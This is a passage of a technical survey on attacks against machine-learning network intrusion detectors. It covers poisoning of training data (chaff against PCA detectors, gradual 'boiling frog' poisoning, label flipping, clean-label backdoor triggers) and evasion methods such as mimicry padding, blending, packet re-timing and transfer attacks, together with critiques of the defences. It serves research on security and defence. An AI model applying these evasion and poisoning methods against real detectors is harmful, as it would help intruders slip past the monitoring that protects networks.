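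The theorem also assumes a fixed radius. Kloft and Laskov defend this by arguing that administrators usually set the threshold by hand, and they warn that learning the radius would expose it to poisoning too. The original running example does learn it, because its threshold is three standard deviations above the mean. Points placed at the edge increase the measured spread, which moves the edge further out. If the attacker supplies 5% of the data, the threshold settles at about 142, compared with about 132 for a fixed radius. At 10% it never settles and rises without limit. The theorem limits the shift to 3.3 megabytes at that share, but the guarantee doesn't hold when the threshold is set in this common way.

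### Pausing when false alarms rise

Kloft and Laskov proposed a safeguard against runaway shifts: if the detector flags more than a share α of honest points, it goes back to a safe earlier state. In the 2010 preprint of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, also switch off learning for a while. They no longer assume that the detector accepts all honest points, but they require honest data to be symmetric around the original mean in the direction of the attack. The expected shift then stays below this limit:

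r × (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

The limit is 3.5 megabytes when v is 10% and α is 0.5%, only slightly more than the simpler model's 3.3 megabytes. The two models give the same limit when α is zero.

The safeguard depends on measuring α, which would be hard for a detector that watches one computer. In the running example, honest hours fall outside the two edges 0.27% of the time, or about one false alarm every 15 days. If the rate rose to 0.5%, there would be one every eight days, and an analyst would need many months to notice the difference. With 1,000 computers, the increase would show within a day or two. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data until there is enough to estimate α, for example for 24 hours. Estimating α also requires someone to identify which alerts are false.

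The safeguard would not work at all with the original one-sided detector, which alerts only on high volumes. As the mean rises during the attack, the detector issues fewer alerts, so the false-alarm rate falls.

Legitimate changes in traffic can also trigger the safeguard. A new job that sends video increases false alarms, so learning stops just when the detector needs to adapt. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that too strict a limit would keep learning switched off almost permanently. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% was high enough to avoid this, but they drew the legitimate traffic repeatedly from the same 500 recorded requests, so normal behaviour never changed.

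### How large a share an exploit needs

To apply the bounds to real attacks, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of requests to a research institute's web server and took 20 exploits from a penetration-testing toolkit. Their detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained. The exploits lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the edge, which in the running example corresponds to hours of 132 to 135 megabytes. Solving the balance for v gives the share of traffic an attacker needs, D/(1 + D), which was between 5.5% and 15.2% for these exploits.

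Simulated attacks closely matched the predictions. For one of the exploits furthest from normal traffic, with a predicted share of 15.2%, the attack worked at 16% and failed at 14%. For the nearest exploit, with a predicted share of 5.5%, it worked at 6% and failed at 4.5%. When the attacker controlled all new data and the detector discarded nearest neighbours, overwriting between 2% and 35% of the initial training points was enough for the attack to succeed.

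Kloft and Laskov argue that generating such a share of the traffic would be very expensive on a highly visible site. But their own server received only about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker could reach 15.2% with about 2,600 extra requests a day, or one every 33 seconds. The need to generate this share protects busy sites far better than quiet ones, although even on a quiet site the defender might notice that much traffic from one source.

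Researchers have also questioned whether the attack points could exist as real traffic. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* objects that, for nonlinear models, earlier attacks such as Kloft and Laskov's gave only the points' coordinates in feature space, not actual inputs. Kloft and Laskov accept that finding a matching input can be hard. In their tests, they approximated the points by joining pieces of ordinary requests, and the mean moved at about half the theoretical speed. They point out that overestimating the attacker is safe in a security proof. This justifies using the theory to set upper limits on how far an attacker can move the detector, but the theory alone does not show that an attacker could reach those limits.

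### Neural networks, labels and backdoors

The attacker's influence is limited because every honest point, wherever it lies, pulls on the same centre. Kloft and Laskov's proofs also cover kernel methods, which map the data into another space where a sphere can correspond to a complicated boundary in the original features. The false-alarm result relies on a symmetry that can fail in that space.

A neural network has no single centre, and one training example can change its output a lot for some inputs and hardly at all for others, so r/n no longer bounds the effect. Where honest traffic is rare, it may do little to counteract poisoned examples. Planning the attack also becomes harder. Against the simple mean, sending the best point at each step is the best strategy overall, but *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) notes that an attacker who alters a stream of training data generally has to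 predict both the future data and how the model will respond to them.

Researchers have mostly studied such detectors by experiment. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites work by Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai on neural detectors that learn online, and observes that such studies provide little evidence about contamination already in the training data when developers build the model. Kloft and Laskov's bounds do not cover that case either, because they assume the detector starts from clean data. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested gradual poisoning of a detector that models normal backbone traffic as a subspace.

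A supervised detector also trains on examples labelled as malicious, so the attacker's points need not look normal to the current model. Barreno and colleagues cite a worst-case result by Kearns and Li that, to guarantee an error rate of at most ε in general, the attacker's share of the training data must stay below ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 0.1%, that is just under 0.1% of the data. This limit is much lower than the shares in the web-server test, but it covers the hardest possible learning problems, and a particular detector may tolerate more.

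Poisoning can do harm even when the labels are correct. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that attackers who can replace each training example with probability p, but must label the replacement correctly, can still raise the error on one chosen test example. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who change only labels. For linear classifiers, it gives a method for computing lower and upper bounds on a dataset's robustness to such an attack on one test example. Neither model requires the attacker to see everything, and *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* shows that even an attacker who knows nothing about the training data or their distribution can provably limit how well some models learn.

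Neither of Kloft and Laskov's protections works against backdoors. Legitimate traffic rarely or never contains the attacker's chosen pattern, so it does not pull the model back where the pattern occurs. Decisions on traffic without the pattern hardly change, so false alarms do not rise and learning does not pause. The attacker's share still matters, but the balance formula does not give a safe value for it.

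Later theory has replaced the single formula with certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a certain amount of damage. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) assumes, as Kloft and Laskov do, that each new point has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker. Its certificates cover attackers who watch the model and adapt while it learns, provided they choose their points from a specified set. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) considers an attacker who knows the model at every training step and can replace a limited number of examples with arbitrary ones. It assumes the order of the training data stays fixed, which suits offline training better than a live network where the intruder chooses when to send traffic.

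In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) derive conditions under which four standard defences resist rapid poisoning by a powerful attacker. They also show that whether a weaker, more realistic attacker succeeds depends on how easy the learning problem is. A defence that works on well-separated classes may therefore fail where malicious and normal traffic overlap.

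Instead of limiting the poisoning, a defender might try to detect it, for example by cleaning the data before training. Warren (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, argues that an attack can't change a model as intended without leaving a statistical link between the poisoned and the clean data, and proves that a test can detect this link. The guarantee depends on a particular mathematical definition of poisoning.

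A detector that keeps learning may already have alarms for concept drift, but these can miss poisoning. Most compare two windows of data, and *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) proves that data can change without setting off such an alarm. If the mix of two kinds of traffic varies in a cycle exactly as long as the window, every window contains the same overall mix. The proof does not show that a poisoner can always hide this way, because dragging a mean in one direction does not fit that pattern. In tests on networks of connected devices, though, *Online AutoML* (2026) found that drift alarms never coincided with examples whose labels an attacker had flipped. With added noise they seldom did, and in one test 1 of 24 alarms fell on a poisoned example.

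## Experiments on recorded traffic: disguising attacks from a trained detector

An intruder who cannot influence the training data has to disguise the attack instead. Since 2002, researchers have measured how well these disguises work, usually by altering a recorded attack and feeding it to a detector they trained themselves.

### Mimicry and blending

The first detectors to face these tests monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file. They stored the short runs of calls that a program made in normal use and flagged any run they had not stored. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, took an existing attack on a file-transfer server and looked for a version that one such detector, pH, would accept. They mostly padded the attack with calls that had no effect. A program can make almost any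 system call with a meaningless argument, so that the call fails but still appears in the record. Enough of these calls, placed between the harmful ones, can make every short run look familiar. Wagner and Soto represented the sequences that pH accepts and the possible versions of the attack as two finite-state automata, then searched for a sequence that belonged to both and found one.

In *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) exploited the length of the runs stored by a detector called stide, which commonly compared six calls at a time. A sequence of seven calls can be new even though both runs of six inside it are familiar, and stide then raises no alert. They rewrote attacks on two Unix programs so that any unfamiliar sequences were too long for stide to detect. A longer window would detect them, but stide would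 then have to learn many more normal sequences and would raise false alarms over those it had missed.

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) applied the idea to network traffic in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*. They targeted PAYL, a detector that compares how often each byte value occurs in a packet with the frequencies it learned from normal packets of the same length. PAYL caught attacks that only re-encoded themselves at random to escape signatures, because random-looking bytes are unusual in web traffic. The blended version replaced the attack's bytes with ones common in normal traffic, added padding to correct the remaining differences, and evaded PAYL. The attacker had the same knowledge as in Fogla and Lee's theoretical work, so they had to estimate PAYL's profile from captured packets.

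These disguises work only against the features they were built for. When Han and colleagues tried earlier attacks, including blending, on newer detectors that ignore packet contents, the attacks had almost no effect. An intruder has to change packet sizes, counts and timing to get past those detectors.

### Editing numbers or sending packets

An intruder has only partial control over such features. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 13 features of a typical flow-based detector into three groups. The intruder can directly change how long an exchange lasts and how many packets and bytes go out. Totals and rates change as a result. The packets and bytes that come back depend on the other machine, and the attack itself usually determines the protocol and ports.

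Suppose an exchange sends 10 packets in 10 seconds, and the detector treats that rate as suspicious. An algorithm that edits the feature table can halve the rate without changing the packet count or duration, but no real exchange could have those values. A real sender has to stretch the exchange to 20 seconds or send half as many packets, and either change may look suspicious. Researchers call these unwanted changes side-effect features, and elShehaby and Matrawy note that they can raise or lower the detector's score. The attack must also still work after the change. A receiver discards packets whose headers give the wrong length, and an attack that relies on the exact text of a request may fail if the text changes.

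Many experiments nevertheless edit the table. In one, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 1.2 million flow records for *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. The most accurate was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees that compare features with fixed cut-offs. It classified 99.98% of records correctly. The researchers then calculated small changes that would make one of the other models, a neural network, misclassify records, and applied the same changes to the forest's input. Shifting each feature by a hundredth of its standard deviation lowered the forest's accuracy by 73 percentage points, while the neural network's accuracy was still 95.5%.

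The forest may be less fragile than it looks, even though a hundredth of a standard deviation is only 0.1 megabytes an hour in the running example. The 30 features include the time of each flow and an identifier for it, both converted to numbers. A model can use the time to learn when the testers ran each attack, and an algorithm can then fool the model by changing the time, which shows little about real intruders. The accuracy figure also counts a port scan labelled as another kind of scan as an error, although an analyst would still get an alert. Raj and colleagues say they are measuring the models' sensitivity, and that real traffic might not be able to produce every change they made.

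### Disguises built from packets

Han and colleagues avoided this problem by altering the packets and letting the detector's software compute the features. Their main target was Kitsune, which consists of autoencoders. These neural networks learn to compress normal input and reproduce it. They reproduce unfamiliar input badly, so the size of the error can serve as an anomaly score.

The attack first uses a surrogate trained on benign traffic to propose feature values that look benign but are as close as possible to those of the original attack. A search then generates many versions of the packet sequence, computes the features of each and keeps the version closest to the proposed values. It can delay packets and insert harmless ones, but it never removes or reorders the originals. In the main tests, the attacker could add one packet for every two in the original and make the attack last up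 to five times as long.

Han and colleagues varied how many of Kitsune's features the attacker knew, but the attacker never saw its output. The table gives the share of malicious packets that Kitsune originally flagged but missed after the attacker changed the traffic.

| Attack | All features known | Half known | None known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scanning for devices | 99% | 99% | 83% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input) | 99% | 99% | 83% |
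| Port scan | 98% | 73% | 36% |
| Flood using a device-discovery protocol | 79% | 69% | 53% |
| Password guessing | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| Flood from many machines | 56% | 41% | 33% |

Knowing Kitsune's features helped the attacker a great deal with the port scan and much less with the botnet. An attacker who knew none of the features still got at least a third of the flagged packets past Kitsune in every case.

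However, these percentages count packets, and an analyst needs only one alert to start investigating. The botnet recording contained 8,079 malicious packets, of which Kitsune originally flagged about 7,400. An attacker who knew all the features would still have set off about 40 alerts, and one who knew none of them about 1,200.

Han and colleagues also checked that the altered attacks still worked by replaying them on a test network of virtual machines. The botnet scan found the same eight vulnerable devices as before. The floods delivered traffic more slowly, which matters because a flood does its damage through volume. At the largest time budget, the rate may fall by as much as four fifths. The method also works offline, so the attacker has to prepare the whole sequence in advance and then replay it.

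Results for one detector are a poor guide to results for another. With the same features and botnet traffic, the attack got 99% of flagged packets past Kitsune's autoencoders but only 34% past an isolation forest, a model that scores records by how easily random cuts separate them from the rest.

An intruder could also change the traffic blindly, without a surrogate or a search. When Han and colleagues spread the botnet's packets out at random intervals, 63% of the previously flagged packets got past Kitsune's model. Between 0.2% and 15% got past five other models that used the same features.

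Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi tested another blind disguise in *When Adversarial Perturbations Meet Concept Drift* (2024). As elShehaby and Matrawy describe it, the intruder adds 1 to 100 random bytes to packets, knowing nothing about the detector or how traffic has changed since the detector was trained. Anyone who controls an infected machine could do this. But blind changes can make an attack easier to detect, and without feedback the intruder cannot tell whether this has happened.

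### Changing only the timing

A sender can change packet timing with less risk of breaking the attack than any other feature. An earlier method called TANTRA learned the typical gaps between benign packets on the target network and sent the attack's packets with similar gaps. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) reports that TANTRA evaded three detectors 99.99% of the time on average, over eight kinds of attack. TANTRA never queried the detectors, but it needed a recording of benign traffic from the target network.

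Ennaji and colleagues tried to do without the recording as well. The detectors in their tests cut traffic into two-second windows and compute five features for each window, including the number of packets and the average gap between them. The attacker sends some packets slightly earlier or later so that they fall into a different window, which changes the features of both windows. For example, a packet delayed from 1.9 to 2.1 seconds after the start moves from the first window to the second. The attacker knows nothing about the model and only has to guess how long the windows are and when they start. No packet moves by more than one second, or by more than the attack's own timing normally varies.

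The researchers tested this on 14 categories of attack from two industrial datasets, using three models. With the one-second limit, success rates ranged from zero to 96%. In one dataset, the success rate was at most 1.4% for floods, scans and password guessing. In the other, the method hid between 79% and 96% of the windows of slow attacks that tie up a server by holding connections open. These attacks spread few packets over many windows, so moving one packet can change a window completely.

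It can even empty the window, which counts as a success in the reported rate. But the packets have only moved to a neighbouring window, where the detector may flag them. Ennaji and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the high figures. They also re-timed recorded packets without sending any, so the tests leave out the irregular delays that a real network adds between the sender and the detector.

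In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) found that a lot can go wrong when computed changes are turned into actual packets. They studied PANDA, an existing attack that represents 235 packets as a square black-and-white image, with one row per packet and one column per bit, so that attacks designed against image recognition can be used on network traffic. The attacker knows the type of model and its features, collects benign traffic, trains a surrogate autoencoder and changes only the 32 columns that encode the gaps between packets.

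The altered images shifted the detector's error as intended. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the same traffic as ordinary packet files and read it back, the error returned almost to its original, suspicious value. They explain that a file stores time in whole microseconds and that each packet must come after the one before it, so saving the traffic undid much of the change. The attack setting they used also changes bits by 0.5, and a packet cannot store half a bit. The mapping between packets and images is reversible in principle, but the attack had produced an image that no packets could match.

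### Attacks that transfer between models

Many of these attacks depend on transfer from a surrogate to the real detector. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, measured this transfer on 6.3 million flow records from several datasets. Alatawi used eight standard algorithms to alter malicious records until they misled a neural network, then tested the altered records on 14 other models. The three strongest algorithms had median success rates between 82% and 88%, while the weakest mostly failed.

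Alatawi gives the disguises' average success rate over all algorithms and models as 41% in the paper's abstract and 56% in its results. The published detection rates fit the higher figure. They also imply that a random forest missed about 71% of the altered records and a model of a different design missed about 25% when tested against the same disguises, although the two had detected 97% and 98% of the unaltered attacks. Combining nine of the best models did not help, as the disguises still succeeded between 52% and 60% of the time.

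The experiment gave the attacker more access than the word "transfer" suggests, because the surrogate used the same features and training records as the target models, and the algorithms edited the feature table directly. Alatawi sent no traffic and presents the results as a test of the models, not of what an intruder could do with packets.

Debicha and colleagues describe a more realistic attacker, an outsider who looks up what kind of devices the target uses, builds a similar network and trains a surrogate detector on its traffic. The attacker then moves the three features the sender controls towards their benign averages, in growing steps, until the surrogate classifies the record as benign. A final check keeps the values within ranges that real traffic could have. In the experiment, however, attacker and defender each received half of the same dataset, so the attacker's imitation network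 matched the target more closely than anyone could achieve by buying similar devices. elShehaby and Matrawy raise the same objection to an earlier attack that Debicha and others published in 2023.

### When the detector retrains every day

A surrogate also goes out of date. If the detector retrains while the attacker is preparing, it may no longer make the mistakes that the attacker found. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this with three models: a simple neural network, a convolutional neural network and a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a popular recording of benign and malicious traffic in which other researchers have found labelling errors. Its files are divided by day. Each simulated day, the researchers retrained the models on a random sample of all the data so far, so that the models would learn the new traffic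 without forgetting the old.

The attacker had full knowledge of the first day's model and could edit the feature table directly, using three standard algorithms to alter the test records. The simplest moves every feature one small step in the direction that increases the model's error, and the other two do this repeatedly in smaller steps. elShehaby and Matrawy then tested the attacks on the first day's model and on the models retrained once and twice. None of the retraining data contained disguised attacks.

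Accuracy fell from at least 99.7% to between 15% and 84% on the first day. After one retraining, it recovered to between 93% and 99.8%. The table breaks down the results for one of the repeated-step algorithms. Its false-alarm rates were calculated from the published precision and recall, or from the accuracy where the model detected nothing. This was possible because the test data contained equal numbers of benign and malicious records.

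| | Before the attack | First day's model | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple neural network:** attacks detected | 100% | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Benign records flagged | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| **Convolutional network:** attacks detected | 100% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Benign records flagged | 0.6% | 75% | 11% | 4% |
| **Support vector machine:** attacks detected | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
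| Benign records flagged | 0.4% | 70% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The fall in accuracy overstates how well an intruder could hide. The researchers also altered benign records to make the models flag them, but an intruder does not control other people's traffic. These false alarms account for most of the convolutional network's loss of accuracy, and it still detected at least 92% of the attacks under all three algorithms.

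Although accuracy recovered with retraining, the simple neural network still missed some attacks. It had detected every attack before the experiment, but after one retraining it missed between 10% and 12% of the disguised ones, and after two it missed 14% under two of the three algorithms. At these rates, an intruder who made ten attempts could expect about one to get through.

The support vector machine went from detecting none of the attacks to detecting all of them after one extra day of training data, which is surprisingly abrupt. One possible reason is that the dataset's makers ran different kinds of attack on different days, so a day's retraining may have changed the models more than it would on an ordinary network. Two retrainings are too few to show how the effect varies.

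Alatawi's results make the recovery more puzzling, because if a disguise made for a neural network often fools a random forest, we would expect it to still fool the same neural network a day later. Alatawi's models had different designs but learned from the same records, whereas elShehaby and Matrawy kept the design and changed the records. Models may therefore get their weak spots mainly from their training data, but the two experiments also used different datasets and attack settings, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

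The attackers in the retraining experiment neither updated their copy of the model nor tried to poison the data for the next one. Retraining made their knowledge out of date but did not make the model harder to fool, so an attacker with a fresh copy could presumably start again. The experiment also took correct labels from the dataset every day, whereas an organisation with a supervised detector would have to find someone to label each day's traffic. Blind padding requires no knowledge of the model, so elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to make little difference to it.

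### Defences and how researchers tested them

One defence is to choose features that an intruder cannot easily change. Han and colleagues ran their own attack against Kitsune, measured how far it pushed each feature towards its target value and removed the 20% of features that moved furthest. In most cases this cut the evasion rate by more than half. The F1-score for ordinary detection, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, changed by less than 5%. elShehaby and Matrawy have proposed a similar approach that scores features by how hard they are to change in real packets. With their approach, an intruder who guesses the features from published research will also often guess wrong.

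Adversarial training, which adds disguised attacks to the training data, has produced conflicting results. Han and colleagues found that its protection was small and unreliable, because it left the easily altered features in place. Alatawi combined it with an ensemble and reduced the average success rate of the disguises to 3%. But Alatawi's training and test examples came from the same eight algorithms, aimed at the same surrogate. A separate classifier could identify which algorithm had altered a record with 97% accuracy, so the algorithms evidently leave recognisable traces. A defence that has learned those traces may do much worse against an intruder who uses a different algorithm.

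Bunzel and Siwakoti built two detectors for PANDA's changes to packet timing. The first looks for errors concentrated in the timing columns. It flagged 99.7% of the altered windows, with 2 false alarms in 39,058 benign or unaltered ones, but it examined the images in memory, before conversion to packets had spoiled the attack. The second examined traffic read back from packet files and flagged 98.6% of the altered windows. By then the original detector rated the altered traffic almost as suspicious as it had before the attack, so the second detector mostly caught attacks that were no longer disguised. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed an attacker who did not know about either detector, and they warn that one who did could change other fields instead.

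Other defences try to mislead or catch an attacker who is probing the model. elShehaby and Matrawy describe AdvGuard, which adds noise to the model's confidence scores so that an attacker cannot tell whether a small change has helped. Ennaji and colleagues describe Blacklight, which looks for the long series of nearly identical inputs that a search produces. Its designers built it for images and text, but searches on network data can also produce such series. In a comparison by Ennaji and colleagues, one attack needed about 29,000 queries to disguise one category of traffic and 329,000 for another, but only ten for a third. Neither defence affects an intruder who develops the attack on a surrogate model and never probes the real one.

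The timing experiment comes closest to a test against an adaptive attacker. Ennaji and colleagues ran their re-timed traffic past several checks for tampering. One check compares the gaps between packets with the normal variation for that flow. The attack is designed to stay within that variation, and over 91% of the altered traffic passed at every setting. A second check, which the attack was not designed to evade, looks for packets that drift away from their expected times. It caught 66% of the traffic when packets could move by up to a second. An attacker who knew about this check could keep the shifts smaller. With a limit of a tenth of a second, it caught only 8%, but the attacker could then move far fewer packets into another window.

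## Experiments on recorded traffic: corrupting the training data

Disguising an attack helps only that attack, whereas corrupting the training data can let an intruder send many later attacks past the detector undisguised. The intruder must first get the corrupted data into the training set. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but may be able to supply new examples, for instance through honeypots, which are decoy machines that defenders set up to collect attacks. The experiments below give the attacker different kinds of access, from sending extra traffic across a network to rewriting the labels in the detector's storage.

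### Tilting a model of backbone traffic

The attacker in the best-known experiment only needs to add traffic. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector for a backbone network, which carries traffic between many smaller networks. Every five minutes the detector reads the total volume on each link and looks for floods within a route, meaning all the traffic that enters the backbone at one site and leaves at another.

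Backbone links carry so much traffic that a flood on one route can disappear in the total. The detector therefore uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Volumes on many links rise and fall together over the day, so a few directions capture most of the normal variation. For the network in the experiment, which had 54 link measurements, four directions were enough. The detector splits each new set of measurements into a part that lies along these directions and a remainder, and applies this rule:

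alert if (length of the remainder)² > threshold

A flood raises the volume only on the links along its route. That pattern fits the normal directions badly, so most of the flood ends up in the remainder.

Before the flood, the attacker makes traffic on the target route more variable. PCA chooses its directions by variance, so enough extra variation tilts one of them towards the pattern the flood will produce. Suppose a flood has a length of 100 units. If it lies at right angles to all the normal directions, the remainder is 100. If one direction tilts to within 30 degrees of it, the remainder is 50, and because the detector squares the length, the score falls to a quarter.

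To send the extra traffic, which Rubinstein and colleagues call chaff, the attacker has to control customers' machines at the entry site or a router there. The attacker cannot delay or remove other people's traffic or falsify the routers' reports. One version of the attacker knows nothing about the traffic and adds a fixed amount at random times. A better-informed version sees the volume on the entry link and adds:

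chaff = max(0, volume − average volume)^θ

Here θ sets the strength of the attack. The formula adds the most chaff when the link is already busy, which raises the peaks further. In the last version, the attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Rubinstein and colleagues call this attacker unrealistic and include it to find the limits of the method. Their approximate solution shows that even this attacker should put all the chaff on the links of the target route.

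The researchers used 2004 recordings of traffic on Abilene, an American research backbone with 12 sites and 144 routes. They trained the detector on one poisoned week, then simulated a flood on every route in each of the next week's 2,016 five-minute intervals. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When the attacker who could see only the entry link raised the average volume on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28%. Against the all-knowing attacker, it missed 38% with the same increase and over 90% with a 30% increase, though that much chaff would probably draw attention.

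Other accounts of this work give slightly different figures. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports a rise from 4% to 24% for 10% more traffic, and Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* reports a sevenfold rise.

A different threshold would not have rescued the detector. With 20% chaff, its average ROC curve was already close to that of random guessing.

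The 28% is an average over routes and intervals, so it is hard to convert into one attacker's chance of success. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that an attacker who fails could try again, but if the detector misses nearly every flood on some routes and hardly any on others, trying again on one of the latter would rarely work. A flood that lasts an hour also has to evade the detector in twelve successive intervals.

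### Boiling the frog

A sudden burst of chaff may set off alerts, and the detector discards whatever it flags before it retrains each week on the previous week's data. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore also tested a gradual attack, known as "boiling frog". In the first week the attacker adds only a little chaff. Most of it passes, so the next model tolerates slightly more variation on that route, and the attacker can add more in the second week.

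When the attacker increased the average volume on the links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed over 70%. When the volume grew by 5% a week or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff. Under the fastest schedule, it rejected much more at first, but the rejection rate fell to about 5% after about a month of poisoning.

The gradual attack helps the attacker because no week looks very different from the one before. Rubinstein and colleagues also present it as needing far less chaff, since poisoning in a single week took an 18% increase to reach the same 50%. But 5% weekly growth compounds to about 16% over three weeks, so the final traffic volume is nearly as high as in the single-week attack, and the total amount of chaff is higher.

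The comparison is loose in any case, because the gradual attack ran on artificial data. The researchers had found that Abilene's traffic changed too much over six months for the detector to work consistently from one week to the next, even without poisoning. They therefore generated weeks of traffic with a stable pattern, and they argue that a detector that fails under such easy conditions has a serious flaw. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show how well gradual poisoning would work amid real changes in traffic, which could hide the chaff or cancel its effect.

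### Robust statistics and cleaning by vote

ANTIDOTE, the defence in the 2009 paper, keeps the basic design but replaces the statistics that a few extreme values can distort. Ordinary PCA looks for directions with a large standard deviation. ANTIDOTE looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = 1.486 × median of |value − median of all values|

If the hourly volumes are 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, their standard deviation is about 8 and their MAD is about 7. If an attacker raises the last value to 400, the standard deviation rises to about 135, but the MAD does not change. Attackers need to control about half of the data to move a median as far as they like.

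ANTIDOTE also replaces the threshold. The original formula assumes that the remainders follow a bell curve, but very large remainders were more common in the Abilene data than a bell curve predicts. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, again using medians.

With 35% poisoning by the all-knowing attacker, the main direction found by ordinary PCA swung towards the target route, while ANTIDOTE's moved noticeably less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE limited evasion better, rejected more of the chaff and protected nearly all routes, with almost no loss of accuracy when nobody was poisoning the data. However, they had designed the chaff to exploit ordinary PCA. An adaptive attacker might spread the same amount of chaff over more intervals to shift the median as well.

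Another defence removes suspicious data before training. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu and colleagues divided the training data into short time slices and trained a small model on each. They then ran every model on every training example and set aside the examples that too many models classified as abnormal. A week contains 56 three-hour slices, so an attack that lasted one afternoon appears in only one or two of them, and the models trained on the others can flag it. The method works with many kinds of anomaly detector and needs no labels.

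This defence is weak against poison that is present all the time. The boiling-frog attacker adds chaff throughout the week, so every small model learns from some of it. Cretu and colleagues therefore proposed sharing models between organisations, since an attacker who poisons one network for months may not be present on another.

### Misleading a signature generator

Some systems generate their own signatures. They collect suspicious traffic, look for byte strings that the samples share, and block later traffic that contains those strings. An attacker can easily add samples to this training data by attacking a honeypot.

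Rubinstein and colleagues describe the "red herring" attack that Newsome, Karp and Song published in 2006. It targets Polygraph, which generates signatures that can require several strings to appear together. The attacker adds irrelevant strings to the first copies of a worm, a program that spreads itself between machines. Polygraph then learns a signature that requires both the essential and the irrelevant strings. Later copies omit an irrelevant string, so they don't match the signature. Checking the labels would not help, because the samples are real attacks and Polygraph correctly treats them as malicious.

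In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, also from 2006, Perdisci and colleagues polluted the collected traffic itself. Their worm sends fake suspicious traffic alongside each real attack, with misleading strings that appear in both. Earlier tests had suggested that Polygraph could cope when 80% of the samples were harmless traffic collected by mistake. When the noise was deliberately chosen, 50% was enough to stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures.

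### Flipping labels

In a label-flipping attack on a supervised detector, the attacker changes training labels, for example from malicious to benign, without changing the features. The attacker needs access to the labelling process or the stored data, and cannot get it just by sending traffic.

In *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS*, Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani flipped randomly chosen labels in two popular datasets and trained a neural network on the result. On the older dataset, CIC-IDS2017, accuracy fell from 98% to 88% when a tenth of the labels were flipped, to 49% when half were, and to 29% when 70% were. The paper does not explain how an intruder would change so many labels.

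Accuracy falls suspiciously closely in step with the share of flipped labels. This would happen if the model had learned the correct labels and the researchers had scored it against test labels that were also flipped. Random errors in the training data should do less damage. If 70% of benign records get one of the dataset's 14 other labels at random, "benign" is still by far their most common label, at 30% compared with 5% for each of the others, so a model could still learn it.

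More recently, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. They relabelled malicious records as benign, which should mislead a detector more than random labelling errors would. At their 10% setting, both models they attacked still classified over 99% of ordinary test records correctly. At 20%, one scored 98.9% and the other 88.2%. The models and test conditions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result adds to the doubt about the steeper decline.

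### Poison with correct labels

An attacker who cannot change labels may still poison the training data by supplying examples that the defender labels correctly, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. Rubinstein's dissertation describes a case from spam filtering in which the attacker sends spam full of words that occur in legitimate mail. Once the defender labels these messages as spam, the filter learns to associate those words with spam. When such messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter blocked 40% of legitimate mail.

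In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), Severi and colleagues applied the idea to network traffic to plant a backdoor. Their attacker can alter training traffic but not its labels or any other part of the training. The attacker uses model-explanation methods to find the most important features, builds a trigger pattern from those features and adds it to traffic that the defender will label as benign. The researchers found that well-chosen triggers worked at very low poisoning rates. They also generated triggers that resemble ordinary traffic, to make the poisoning harder to notice.

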